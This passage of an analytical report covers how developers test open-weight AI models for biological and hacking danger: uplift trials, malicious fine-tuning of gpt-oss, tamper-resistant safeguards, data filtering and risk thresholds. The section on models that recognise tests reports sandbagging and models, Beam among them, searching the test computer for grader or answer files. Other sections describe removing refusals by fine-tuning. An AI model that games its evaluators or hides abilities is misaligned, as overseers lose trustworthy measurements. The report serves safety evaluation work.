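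Agent tasks are closer still. Beam passed 23 of 28 scored attempts at ten DNA design tasks and solved each task at least once. Software checked the designs, and nobody tried them in a laboratory. The common agent task for hacking is a capture-the-flag challenge, in which the model has to break into a computer and find a hidden piece of text. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that models quickly solved challenges of low and medium difficulty but failed those that needed long planning. When a first approach went wrong, the models rarely found another. The researchers, from Shanghai AI Laboratory, use these challenges to estimate how much a model could help a human hacker, and use 32 simulated environments to test whether it can attack alone.

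A simulation can also record partial progress. On AISI's 32-step network, a test that counted only complete takeovers would have missed most of the difference between GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. When every model scores zero, *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* suggests breaking the task into smaller steps and estimating the chance of success at each. Partial scores give warning before a model can do the whole task. Such warnings can go out of date quickly. Liu and colleagues tested models available by January 2026, and by July Kimi K3 had completed AISI's entire attack once.

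### Trials with people

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with only the other resources they have. An uplift trial gives one group the model and compares its results with those of a control group. The early trials mostly asked for written plans. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) lists two, with 45 and 100 participants, that tested whether language models helped people more than internet access alone. Neither found a statistically significant gain.

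Meta ran its own trial before it published the weights of Llama 3.1 in July 2024. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how teams of two, with either no formal training or a moderate amount, had six hours to write a fictitious plan for a biological or chemical attack. The control teams had the internet, while the rest also had Llama 3 with web search, tools for running code and a library of hundreds of scientific papers. Meta found no significant uplift and judged the added risk from release to be low. The elicitation was good for its time, but the trial tested only written plans, not laboratory work.

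*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024) describes a hacking trial at Meta that had a different weakness. Its 62 volunteers, all Meta employees, worked for an hour with a search engine, then for an hour with a search engine and Llama 3. Everyone used the model in the second hour, when they also faced a new challenge, so practice, tiredness or an easier challenge could have hidden or exaggerated the model's effect.

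*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports a laboratory trial of whether AI models help novices do biology work. Between June and August 2025 the research group Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, although half came from biological fields. A statistician randomly assigned them to two groups. The first, of 77 people, could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked.

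Participants received goals but no instructions, and had to find suitable procedures and materials themselves. Together, the five tasks modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, with a type of virus that laboratories use to carry genes. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Hong and colleagues chose the main outcome in advance, which was completing all three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus). Four of the 77 people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), a difference well within what chance would produce (P = 0.759).

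The models seemed to help with individual steps. In the group with models, 68.8% of people succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% in the other group, a difference just short of the usual standard of statistical significance (P = 0.059). They also succeeded about six days sooner. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the group with models completed the step. But the models often recommended the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA, and both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

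After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI made success at a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. AI access could therefore have modestly reduced the chance of success, had no effect or doubled it, but a fivefold gain is very unlikely. Because this analysis was post hoc, it is weaker evidence than the main outcome.

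The trial was also small enough that it could easily have missed a doubling of the odds of success. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group to finish, and with so few finishers the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that large. They warn against using the result as an estimate of the worst case. The models date from mid-2025, and later ones may help more. A real attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the participants didn't have to do.

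A trial of work done entirely on a computer had a very different result. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices questions and programming tasks from eight biology tests, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), and beat experts on three of the four tests for which expert scores were available. The two trials used models of the same generation, so newer models cannot explain the gap. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the trials, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. If so, the danger depends heavily on the second step of Larch's argument, because a model that supplies missing knowledge is a much less serious problem if what stops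 attackers is the lab work.

The laboratory result surprised experts and experienced forecasters, who had predicted that 27% of people with access to AI models and 12% of those without would complete the core tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that their estimates of biological risk moved closer together once they knew the result and each other's forecasts. Narrowing a disagreement in this way is useful even when a trial can't determine the size of the effect.

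Such trials are hard to fit into a release schedule. According to METR's account, by one of the trial's authors, the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was running. METR proposes running a large trial about every six months and relying on quicker tests in between. But it limits the proposal to releases that a developer can reverse, so for open weights the trial has to come before the release.

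Reflection AI ran a quicker trial before publishing Beam. Twenty people without scientific training had five hours to write a plan for recreating the 1918 influenza virus, ten with Beam and ten with Kimi K3. A specialist graded the plans against 14 criteria. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but nine of the Beam users and eight of the Kimi K3 users scored zero. One Kimi K3 user scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

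Reflection AI acknowledges that the result isn't statistically significant, yet concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial cannot support this conclusion because it had no group working without a model, so it didn't measure how much either model helped beyond what the internet already offers. Ten people are also too few to detect occasional successes. If one person in 20 could write a workable plan with the model's help, a group of ten would include no such person 60% of the time. Beam's low scores may also partly reflect refusals. In a separate test, Beam refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%, and anyone with the weights can remove that difference.

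### Rare successes

Suppose that Larch's new model fails all 30 attempts to take over the simulated network. If its true chance of success on each attempt is *p*, the chance of 30 failures in a row is (1 − *p*)³⁰. For a model that succeeds one time in ten, this is about 4%. The chance is 5% when *p* is 9.5%, and the rule of dividing 3 by the number of trials gives a similar figure, 10%. Larch can therefore be about 95% confident that the success rate is below 10%, but it cannot conclude that the rate is zero.

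An attacker needs only one success. If the true success rate is 1%, the chance of at least one success in 300 independent attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. AISI put the price of one run of its attack with DeepSeek's V4-Pro at $1.19, so 300 runs would cost about $357. The provider of a hosted model might notice and step in, but it can't limit attempts on a model that has been downloaded. Larch would need about 300 attempts without a success to bring its upper bound down to 1%, and about 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1%.

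This calculation favours the attacker by assuming that attempts are independent and that the attacker can recognise a success. If the model fails because it lacks a particular piece of knowledge, it will fail the 300th attempt for the same reason as the first. A hacker usually knows at once whether a break-in has worked, so repeated attempts are a threat. Someone with 300 different laboratory plans has no quick way to tell which would work, and trying even one could take weeks, so a low success rate is more reassuring in biology than in hacking.

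The number of attempts also changes how models rank. Reflection AI gave each model three attempts at every task in a second group of ten agent tasks, about evading biosecurity checks. Beam's average score was 27.9%, eleventh of the 13 models. When only the best of the three attempts counted, Beam scored 51.6% and came fifth. This higher score is a better guide to what a patient attacker could get than the average, which estimates the result of a single try.

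A small sample gives only a rough estimate of how often a model succeeds. Kimi K3 completed the full attack on AISI's network in one of ten attempts, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%. But that one success proves that the model can complete the attack, a possibility that even 30 failures could not have ruled out.

### Weak elicitation

A test measures a model together with the tools, prompts and people around it, and weakness in any of these makes the model look less capable. Zhang and colleagues found that models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were failing to draw out abilities the models had. In Active Site's trial, 40% of the participants with access to models never showed them a photograph of their work. More practice might have helped, although participants who used the models more heavily did no better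 at growing cells.

Small technical faults can have the same effect. Some models copied a stray dollar sign from Reflection AI's formatting instructions into their answers, which the scoring program would then have treated as missing. The company corrected this for every model. It also dropped two of Beam's 30 DNA design attempts from the score because Beam kept calling a tool incorrectly until time ran out. Someone determined to use the model could fix that fault or allow more time.

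METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found commitments to elicit models' full capabilities in seven of 12 developers' policies. In its policy, Anthropic promised to test versions without harmlessness training and to consider what realistic attackers could add, such as better tools and expert prompting. OpenAI's policy called for testing a version that almost never refuses, using the most capable settings and, if the company plans to release the weights, fine-tuning. OpenAI still treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what people may later get from the model, which is the right way to read a score for an open-weight model.

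### Models that recognise tests

A model that recognises a test may not behave as it would in ordinary use. The most worrying possibility is sandbagging, which Liu and colleagues define as deliberately underperforming to hide an ability, often to avoid extra oversight. By 2025, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI called for developers to guard against it, according to METR's comparison. In 2026, Fangcun warned that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash often seemed to recognise its tests.

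Reflection AI read the records of the DNA design attempts and found that several models had discussed how a grader would probably mark them, and some had searched the test computer for information about the evaluation. Beam looked for files whose names suggested graders or expected answers. The searches found nothing useful. GLM-5.2 got a perfect score and hardly mentioned the grading.

Trying to please a grader should raise a model's score, which could make a harmless model look dangerous. For an open-weight release, that is a less serious mistake than making a dangerous model look harmless. But trying to please a grader can also lower the score. On the tasks about evading biosecurity checks, Beam often assumed that the evaluator would check only part of the work, prepared its answer accordingly, and received little or no credit. A low score on such a task may therefore reflect a wrong guess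 about the evaluator rather than a lack of ability.

Testers keep answers and grading rules off the test computer, make the task look like ordinary work, and read what the model wrote as well as checking its score. They can also train the model directly on the task, which rewards it for showing an ability it might otherwise hide. None of these methods is certain to work. For example, testers who read the model's output can tell that it suspected a test only if it wrote that down.

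### Claims by comparison

These difficulties already prevent developers from making the inability argument for the most capable models. Zhang reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it could not confidently rule out, even after extensive testing, that the model would help moderately resourced state programmes develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic expected that a clear answer might soon be difficult or impossible to get.

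Some developers instead compare their models with others. Under its policy, G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, presumes that a model is below the threshold if it scores lower on relevant tests than another organisation's model that evaluators have already placed definitively below it. Reflection AI rated Beam's effect on biological risk as "Limited", meaning it found no material increase in danger relative to comparable open-weight models.

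A comparison between two models is easier to defend than an absolute claim about one, because both take the same test and some of its faults affect them equally. The comparison's value depends on what is known about the reference model. G42's rule requires that someone has shown the reference model to be safe enough. Reflection AI's rating requires only that similar models are already available, so it would allow the release of a dangerous model if a similarly dangerous one was already available.

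## Testing a model after malicious fine-tuning

A comparison like Reflection AI's depends on which version of each model the testers use, because refusals can hide what a model is able to do. For example, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, published in August 2025, scored zero on a set of written questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained it further, as an attacker might, it scored above the level of human experts, which OpenAI put at about 20%.

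The scores that matter come in a fixed order:

score of the released version ≤ best score the testers can get by changing the weights ≤ best score anyone will ever get

Testers use malicious fine-tuning to estimate how much more capable a model could be made at harmful tasks than it appears as released. Even a thorough attempt by the developer may underestimate the worst case, because someone else may later get a higher score from the same weights.

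### The attacker OpenAI played

In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a second delay to the release of gpt-oss. Silicon UK's *OpenAI Delays Open Source Model Indefinitely* quotes him as saying that the company needed time for more safety tests because published weights "can't be pulled back". *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a study by OpenAI staff (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), describes the main test from this period. It examined how dangerous a capable attacker could make gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two gpt-oss models.

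"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumes an attacker who understands machine learning, has good reinforcement learning systems, can collect specialist data and can spend a seven-figure dollar sum on computing, but cannot build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This limit is sensible because anyone who could build such a model would gain little from the release.

OpenAI then attacked the model in two ways, using the training system it uses for its own reasoning models. It first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, and the model kept its score on a difficult science test. OpenAI then also trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology and, separately, in hacking.

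The first attack was realistic. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* reports that hundreds of abliterated versions of gpt-oss have appeared since its release. It is harder to judge whether the second is realistic, because people who train a model for harm have little reason to publish the result.

OpenAI compared the retrained model with its own closed model, o3, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. The comparison with o3 mattered most because OpenAI had judged that o3 was below the "High" capability level in both biology and hacking. In biology, OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines High as the ability to give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats.

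### What the attack achieved in biology

For biology, OpenAI trained the model to search the web while it worked, and gave it specialist material to practise on. The table shows how the retrained model did on the four main tests.

| Test | Task | Expert score | Compared with o3 | Compared with the open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtocolQA | Find the mistake in a laboratory procedure | 54% | Lower | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
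| Tacit knowledge | Answer multiple-choice questions about practical know-how | 80% | One point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Gryphon Free Response | Write long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat | About 20% | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| TroubleshootingBench | Explain what went wrong in procedures that cannot be found online | Set by 12 experts with doctorates | Lower | Clearly above all three |

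The expert scores are not all averages. The ProtocolQA figure, for example, is the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, and the retrained model did not reach it. The nonprofit SecureBio ran four more biology tests with OpenAI. On average, the retrained model did about as well as o3 on them and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with web access.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss would add at most a little to the biological ability available from open models. This conclusion is more cautious than it looks, because OpenAI had not maliciously fine-tuned the other open models, so their scores understate what an attacker could get from them. The researchers also found that, on most tests, another open model already did about as well as the released gpt-oss did without web access.

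Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and using the browser. This is worrying because removing refusals is cheap and the released gpt-oss could already use a browser. An attacker with far less than a seven-figure budget could probably have achieved much of the gain.

### What it achieved in hacking

For hacking, OpenAI trained the model on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept the professional-level ones for the final test. The model's score on those rose slightly, by less than the margin of error, and every version of gpt-oss scored below o3. OpenAI also tested the models on five simulated networks, four of which it classed as easy. None, including o3, completed any network without hints.

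The attack gained so little partly because the original gpt-oss never refused in these tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Web access didn't help much either. The retrained model didn't try to browse in 74% of cases, and it found something useful by browsing in only 4%. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands, misusing tools and abandoning promising approaches. OpenAI tried several other ways to raise the score, including training on another model's successful solutions, but none added more than four percentage points.

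Repeated attempts were more effective. Unlike the calculation for Larch, Wallace and colleagues' estimate allowed for a model repeating its mistakes. They put the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts at

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^α),

where *p* is the chance of success on a single attempt and α reflects how closely the attempts resemble one another. If α is 1, they are independent. If α is 0.5, 100 attempts are worth only 10 independent ones. From the model's results, the researchers estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. They thought this feasible for a well-resourced attacker searching public code for flaws in private, but likely to deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

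### METR's review

Before running the final experiments, OpenAI asked METR and other outside groups to review its method. METR received an early draft of the study, a description of the training data and records of tests on o4-mini, a closed model OpenAI had first tried the attack on. METR was therefore reviewing a trial run, and OpenAI could still change the test of gpt-oss.

OpenAI asked only for recommendations that concerned catastrophic risk and would either draw out more of the model's ability or add tests. They also had to be possible within 14 business days using data that OpenAI could obtain. METR did not assess the model as a whole or judge whether OpenAI should publish it.

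METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned ProtocolQA, because it was the only one of OpenAI's four biology tests at the time on which o3 had not beaten the experts. A model that also beat the experts on ProtocolQA might therefore count as High.

OpenAI made several changes in response:

- It corrected a fault in ProtocolQA that had inflated scores, and retested every model.
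- It gave gpt-oss practice material that more closely resembled ProtocolQA.
- It stated what money, skill and data the attacker would have.
- It reported results for a version with only the refusals removed, so that readers could separate unwillingness from inability.
- It published results showing whether more computing at the time of the test would raise the scores.

These were substantial improvements. The fault in ProtocolQA alone could have distorted the comparison between models on the test that seemed to matter most.

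OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, while METR's table adds up to eight. The difference may be the urgent recommendation that OpenAI state clearly what results would lead it to rate a model High, which METR classed as only partly addressed. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but did not tell METR what they were, how it had chosen them or how it had registered them. By METR's count, OpenAI adopted only two of the six recommendations for additional tests.

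METR could therefore judge whether OpenAI had tried hard to raise the scores, but not whether the scores were low enough. It also worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval before publication. METR says that, at OpenAI's request, it removed a reference to differences between the draft and the published study, but that OpenAI's review did not change its conclusions.

Transformer criticises OpenAI for tying the release decision to its internal frameworks and making it "without external oversight". The criticism of the decision is fair, because no outsider knew OpenAI's thresholds or had the power to stop the release. But it understates the role of outsiders in the testing, since they improved the method and SecureBio helped run some of the tests.

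### Does the conclusion follow?

OpenAI's case that gpt-oss was below High relies on two claims: that o3 was below High, and that even a strong attacker could not make gpt-oss much more capable than o3.

The second claim depends on how strong the attack was. OpenAI had better training methods and more expertise than most criminals, and it tried several approaches. But Wallace and colleagues list ways their attack may have fallen short. They used a fairly small set of training data, with no examples of attacks on previously unknown flaws in real software. Their tools were basic, although earlier research had found that better tools for planning and dividing up work improve hacking results. They also did not try to restore the material on biological and other weapons that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, as a patient attacker might.

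METR describes another possibility that OpenAI had excluded. A biology company with more money than the assumed attacker might retrain gpt-oss extensively for legitimate research and publish the result. A criminal could then start from that version without the company's skill or budget. A test with a seven-figure budget would not show how dangerous that version could be.

Using o3 as a yardstick is more doubtful in biology than in hacking. OpenAI considered even its best released models well below High in hacking, but o3 had already beaten the experts on most of its biology tests. OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High in biology in July 2025, less than three weeks before it published gpt-oss. The retrained gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on three of the main tests but about the same on SecureBio's, and some of the scores had margins of error of several points. The evidence therefore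 better supports the conclusion that the retrained model was about as capable as o3 than that it was safely below it. If the High threshold was only a little above o3, tests that fell modestly short of eliciting the model's full ability could have missed that it crossed the threshold.

The comparison with other open models is more reliable, since OpenAI had put those models at a disadvantage and still found only a small difference. But it supports a different claim, that the release added little to existing risk. Wallace and colleagues warn that several releases could each pass such a test and still, together, bring open models to a dangerous level.

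These results also go out of date. The claim that gpt-oss added little has become easier to defend since 2025, because stronger open models are now available. But the estimate of what an attacker could do with gpt-oss has become less reliable, because attackers can now combine the same weights with newer tools and training data. Neither result is much evidence about a newer model. In August 2025, OpenAI's strongest comparison model could not complete even the easy simulated networks without hints. Less than a year later, the open-weight Kimi K3 completed AISI's 32-step attack. The networks were different, but a developer publishing a model like Kimi K3 could not rely on the gpt-oss study.

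### Safeguards added after training

If malicious fine-tuning reveals a dangerous ability, the developer needs a safeguard that survives the same fine-tuning. Researchers often measure a safeguard's durability by the number of training steps it withstands. In each step, the attacker shows the model a small batch of examples and adjusts the weights slightly. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) found that researchers had consistently undone the best safety training within dozens of steps. Some inventors of tamper-resistant methods report that their models withstand training on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attacked such models, the best lasted only several hundred steps.

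Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, offer an explanation for this difference. They examined 15 defences and found that each one prepares for a limited attacker. In one common design, the developer looks for weights θ that keep

the largest value of L(θ + δ), for all δ in Δ,

as small as possible. Here δ is a change that an attacker might make, Δ is the set of changes the developer has prepared for, and L is higher when the model behaves unsafely or unhelpfully. The model stays safe after any change in Δ, but the attacker can keep training until the weights have moved outside it.

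Other defences fail for similar reasons. Some disrupt the model's internal representation of harmful material, but an attacker can rebuild it. Others train the model to withstand a short simulated attack, so a longer one may still work. A third group links harmful training to a loss of general ability, so that an attacker would get a model that complies with harmful requests but is useless. This link also depends on the weights, and the developer cannot maintain it once someone else is changing them.

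To test the explanation, Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences to four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples at three different learning rates, going through the full set three times in each run. In all 72 runs, the model was more harmful at the end than at release. Harmfulness rose by an average of 0.372 on a standard scale from 0 to 1. In the most aggressive attacks on Llama 3.1, all six defended models finished within 0.013 of the undefended one.

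The count of 72 out of 72 slightly overstates the failure, because it includes any increase, however small. One defence kept harmfulness low on one of the four models throughout, and in several runs the attacker also damaged the model's general ability. But the researchers used a simple attack, which only trained for longer and was not adapted to each defence as a determined attacker's would be. Their results therefore probably make the defences look stronger than they are, at least on models of this size.

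### Leaving the knowledge out

A more promising approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. They wanted the models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons but otherwise learn as usual.

Their filter worked in two stages. A program first searched each document for words from a blocklist, such as "pathogen". Documents with fewer than two of these words went straight into the training data, and the rest went to a small AI model that judged whether the content was a concern. Because most documents skipped the second stage, filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training. The researchers also tried a stricter version that discarded every document with two or more blocklist words. This removed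 about 8% of the main training documents, many of them harmless, without noticeably reducing the model's ability in other subjects.

The researchers attacked the filtered models with up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of scientific text related to biological threats. The models substantially resisted relearning the material, and did so for more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after training.

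O'Brien and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on harmless text from Wikipedia. The filtered models did not regain the missing knowledge, but circuit breaking, one of the added safeguards, quickly stopped working. Circuit breaking scrambles a model's internal activity when it processes harmful material but leaves the underlying knowledge in place for later training to bring back, whereas a filtered model has much less of that knowledge to recover.

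The attack on the filtered models took only 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, or 34 processor-hours, a tiny fraction of what OpenAI's attacker could afford with a seven-figure budget. The experiment shows that filtering increases the computing an attack needs much more than earlier methods do, but from a very low starting point, so the result isn't evidence that filtering would stop an attacker with that budget.

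The tests were also limited because O'Brien and colleagues used multiple-choice biology questions as a safe substitute for testing dangerous ability. Always choosing the longest answer was correct for 46% of the original set, so they removed questions that other models could guess without seeing the question text. The remaining questions still measured knowledge, not practical skill. Their models were also small, and Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* raises the possibility that a more capable model could work out the missing knowledge by general reasoning.

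### Information supplied at run time

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that somebody gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and filtered models did well on them when given the relevant summary. Circuit breaking prevented this, so it complements filtering. But when the researchers fine-tuned the models and also supplied the summaries, none of the defences worked, alone or in combination.

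This is a serious gap, because a user can connect an open model to a search engine or a folder of scientific papers. O'Brien and colleagues reply that if the information is easy to find, a person could find it without the model, so the model adds little. This is persuasive for simple facts, but less so for work that involves knowing what to look for and combining what several papers say. Casper and colleagues note that human experts search their own subject better than non-experts do, and that the same may be true of models. If so, a filtered model would still be worse at such work than an unfiltered one, but they knew of no direct test of this on large models.

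OpenAI's experience with filtering was less encouraging. It removed some hazardous material from the training data for gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount it used from several biology datasets. But after OpenAI removed both models' refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, whose biology data had not been halved.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to, because O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove almost everything on the subject, while OpenAI's comparison mainly tested the effect of using half as much of certain datasets. A model can learn a fact from a dozen documents as well as from two dozen. Casper and colleagues also suspect that the details of the filter matter, although their paper shares several authors with *Deep Ignorance*, including the two who led it. They add that developers rarely disclose how much they filtered, which makes it hard to tell what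 works.

Filtering is probably least useful against hacking. Attackers and defenders use the same knowledge of software flaws, so removing it would make the model worse at legitimate security work. In the gpt-oss tests, the model failed at hacking mainly because it managed its time and tools badly. Developers are trying hard to improve those skills for ordinary programming, and filtering out hacking material would not stop that improvement from helping attackers too.

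### Who else runs the test

In March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of only one frontier open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing it after malicious fine-tuning before release. Transformer reported that DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable tests. DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025, and Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reported that the accompanying document mentioned no safety testing before release. DeepSeek may have tested the model privately, but outsiders had no way to know.

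Practice has changed somewhat since then. In 2026 Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of its Inkling models to comply with harmful requests and reported no new uplift with weapons or hacking. It gave no scores and described no training to raise ability in either field, which is the more expensive half of OpenAI's attack. In November 2026, Tse and colleagues called adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before publishing the weights of a frontier model. DeepSeek's promise in December 2026 to test without its hosted service's guardrails is also progress, but turning off those external guardrails does not retrain the weights.

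Cost may be one reason developers leave the test out. A seven-figure computing budget is large for a small company, and few companies have OpenAI's expertise in reinforcement learning. But anyone who can train a frontier model can afford the first half of the attack, which seems to have mattered a great deal in biology. Developers also lack an agreed method. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers could be tempted to add superficial safeguards that withstand only the attacks they chose to report. Attackers can also merge, compress or edit a model, and researchers have studied defences against these changes much less than defences against fine-tuning.

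The test would be especially informative for Tencent's Hy4 and Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro because, according to Ding and Anderson, their developers weakened the models' hacking skills before release. How much protection this gives depends on the method they used. Earlier research that O'Brien and colleagues quote found that fine-tuning usually adds only a thin "wrapper" over a model's abilities, and that a little more training can restore the abilities underneath. If Tencent and Moonshot used ordinary fine-tuning, attackers may be able to restore the hacking skills quickly. The companies could find out by trying to do so themselves before they publish the weights.

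## Setting the capability thresholds

However good the test of a retrained model is, the developer must still decide which score is too high. Developers can set this threshold in two ways. An absolute threshold is a specific ability or harm, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon, and doesn't change with what other companies do. A relative threshold depends on how the new model compares with models that people can already use. OpenAI used both for gpt-oss when it argued that the retrained model was below its High threshold and added little to what other open models could do. The two thresholds can lead to opposite decisions, because a dangerous model may add almost nothing to the existing danger.

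### Thresholds that name a harm

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model's capability is High if it could amplify existing routes to such harm, and Critical if it could open new ones. OpenAI promises sufficient safeguards before it deploys a High model, and also during development for a Critical model, because such a model could do damage before its release.

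In biology, a model reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or run the whole process of making one through laboratory equipment without a human. In hacking, a model can reach Critical by being able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help.

Three other large developers set their thresholds in a similar way. The table shows the lowest level at which each of the four policies treats a model as seriously dangerous, using the versions compared in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025).

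| Policy | Biological and chemical weapons | Hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 2.2 (May 2025) | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make or obtain such weapons and use them | No formal threshold |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Gives novices meaningful help to create known threats | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of valuable flaws |
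| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 (September 2025) | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add harm on a severe scale |
| Meta, Frontier AI Framework 1.1 (July 2025) | Helps people of low or moderate skill to produce known weapons of medium impact | Takes over a well-protected corporate network from start to finish |

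Anthropic has moved to a third version of its policy, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Meta with a newer framework that gives more detail on how the company identifies risks.

None of the four versions sets a separate, lower level for published weights. As late as November 2026, Tse and colleagues wrote that nobody had set out risk thresholds specific to open-weight models. OpenAI and Meta adjust the assessment instead. OpenAI adds fine-tuning to its tests when it plans to publish the weights, and Meta judges the risk based on how it intends to release the model.

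The policies do imply a limit on publication, however. METR found that developers' policies commonly pair capability thresholds with security measures to keep unauthorised people away from the weights. If a company has promised to guard the weights of any model that crosses a threshold, it would break that promise by posting those weights on Hugging Face. These companies must therefore stop publishing weights at the first threshold that requires strong security, even if their policies never mention open weights.

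The weak point of absolute thresholds is their wording, because terms such as "meaningful" help and "severe" harm leave a lot to the judgment of the people who apply them. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for signatories to set clear and measurable thresholds for each systemic risk (its term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models), and in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging Google DeepMind to make its thresholds measurable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored 12 developers' policies on 65 criteria. A company that copied the best practice of every competitor would have scored 54%, three times the median. This suggests that developers could make their thresholds less vague, though the evidence is indirect because the criteria cover much more than thresholds.

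A numerical threshold would be clearer, like the limit of 30 successful break-ins that Larch set for its first model. But that limit is based on the team's judgement of what would help criminals, and if the judgement was wrong, the limit is wrong too, however precise it is.

Some absolute thresholds also contain a comparison. OpenAI's High level in biology depends on how much a model helps a novice relative to the tools available in 2021. The fixed date matters because if OpenAI compared each new model with last month's tools, a model could give detailed help with a pathogen and still count as adding nothing, since last month's models gave the same help. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely" enable an attack, meaning that attackers couldn't carry it out with what they already have. That standard has no fixed date, so it can loosen as other tools improve.

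### Marginal risk

Marginal risk is the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible:

marginal risk = expected harm if the developer publishes − expected harm if it does not.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned this into a procedure. They were responding to studies that showed an open model doing something harmful without checking whether a search engine or a closed model could do the same. An analyst following their procedure would:

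1. describe the threat, including who would attack and how;
2. estimate the risk that exists without open models;
3. examine the defences that already exist;
4. look for evidence that open models add to the risk;
5. consider how easily people could defend against the addition;
6. state the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the procedure to two threats. They judged that open models then added little to the risk of attackers finding software flaws, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the same models. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, they judged the added risk considerable. A marginal standard can therefore count against a release as well as for it. They made the hacking judgement in early 2024, more than two years before Kimi K3 completed AISI's simulated attack, so it is weak evidence about the models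 that developers publish now.

The second step, choosing the baseline, largely determines the result. A developer could compare its model with the internet alone, the best open-weight model or the best closed one. Tse and colleagues accept that a model adds minimal risk if its abilities are already cheap and accessible elsewhere. But a closed model behind filters and account bans is not accessible to criminals in this sense.

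An existing open-weight model is a better baseline, because criminals can already use it without safeguards. This baseline is hard to dispute when deciding which models' weights to secure, since a thief would gain little by stealing a model weaker than one available for free. *Safety Security Framework* (2025), a sample policy published by METR, exempts models inferior to an available open-weight model from certain requirements for securing weights.

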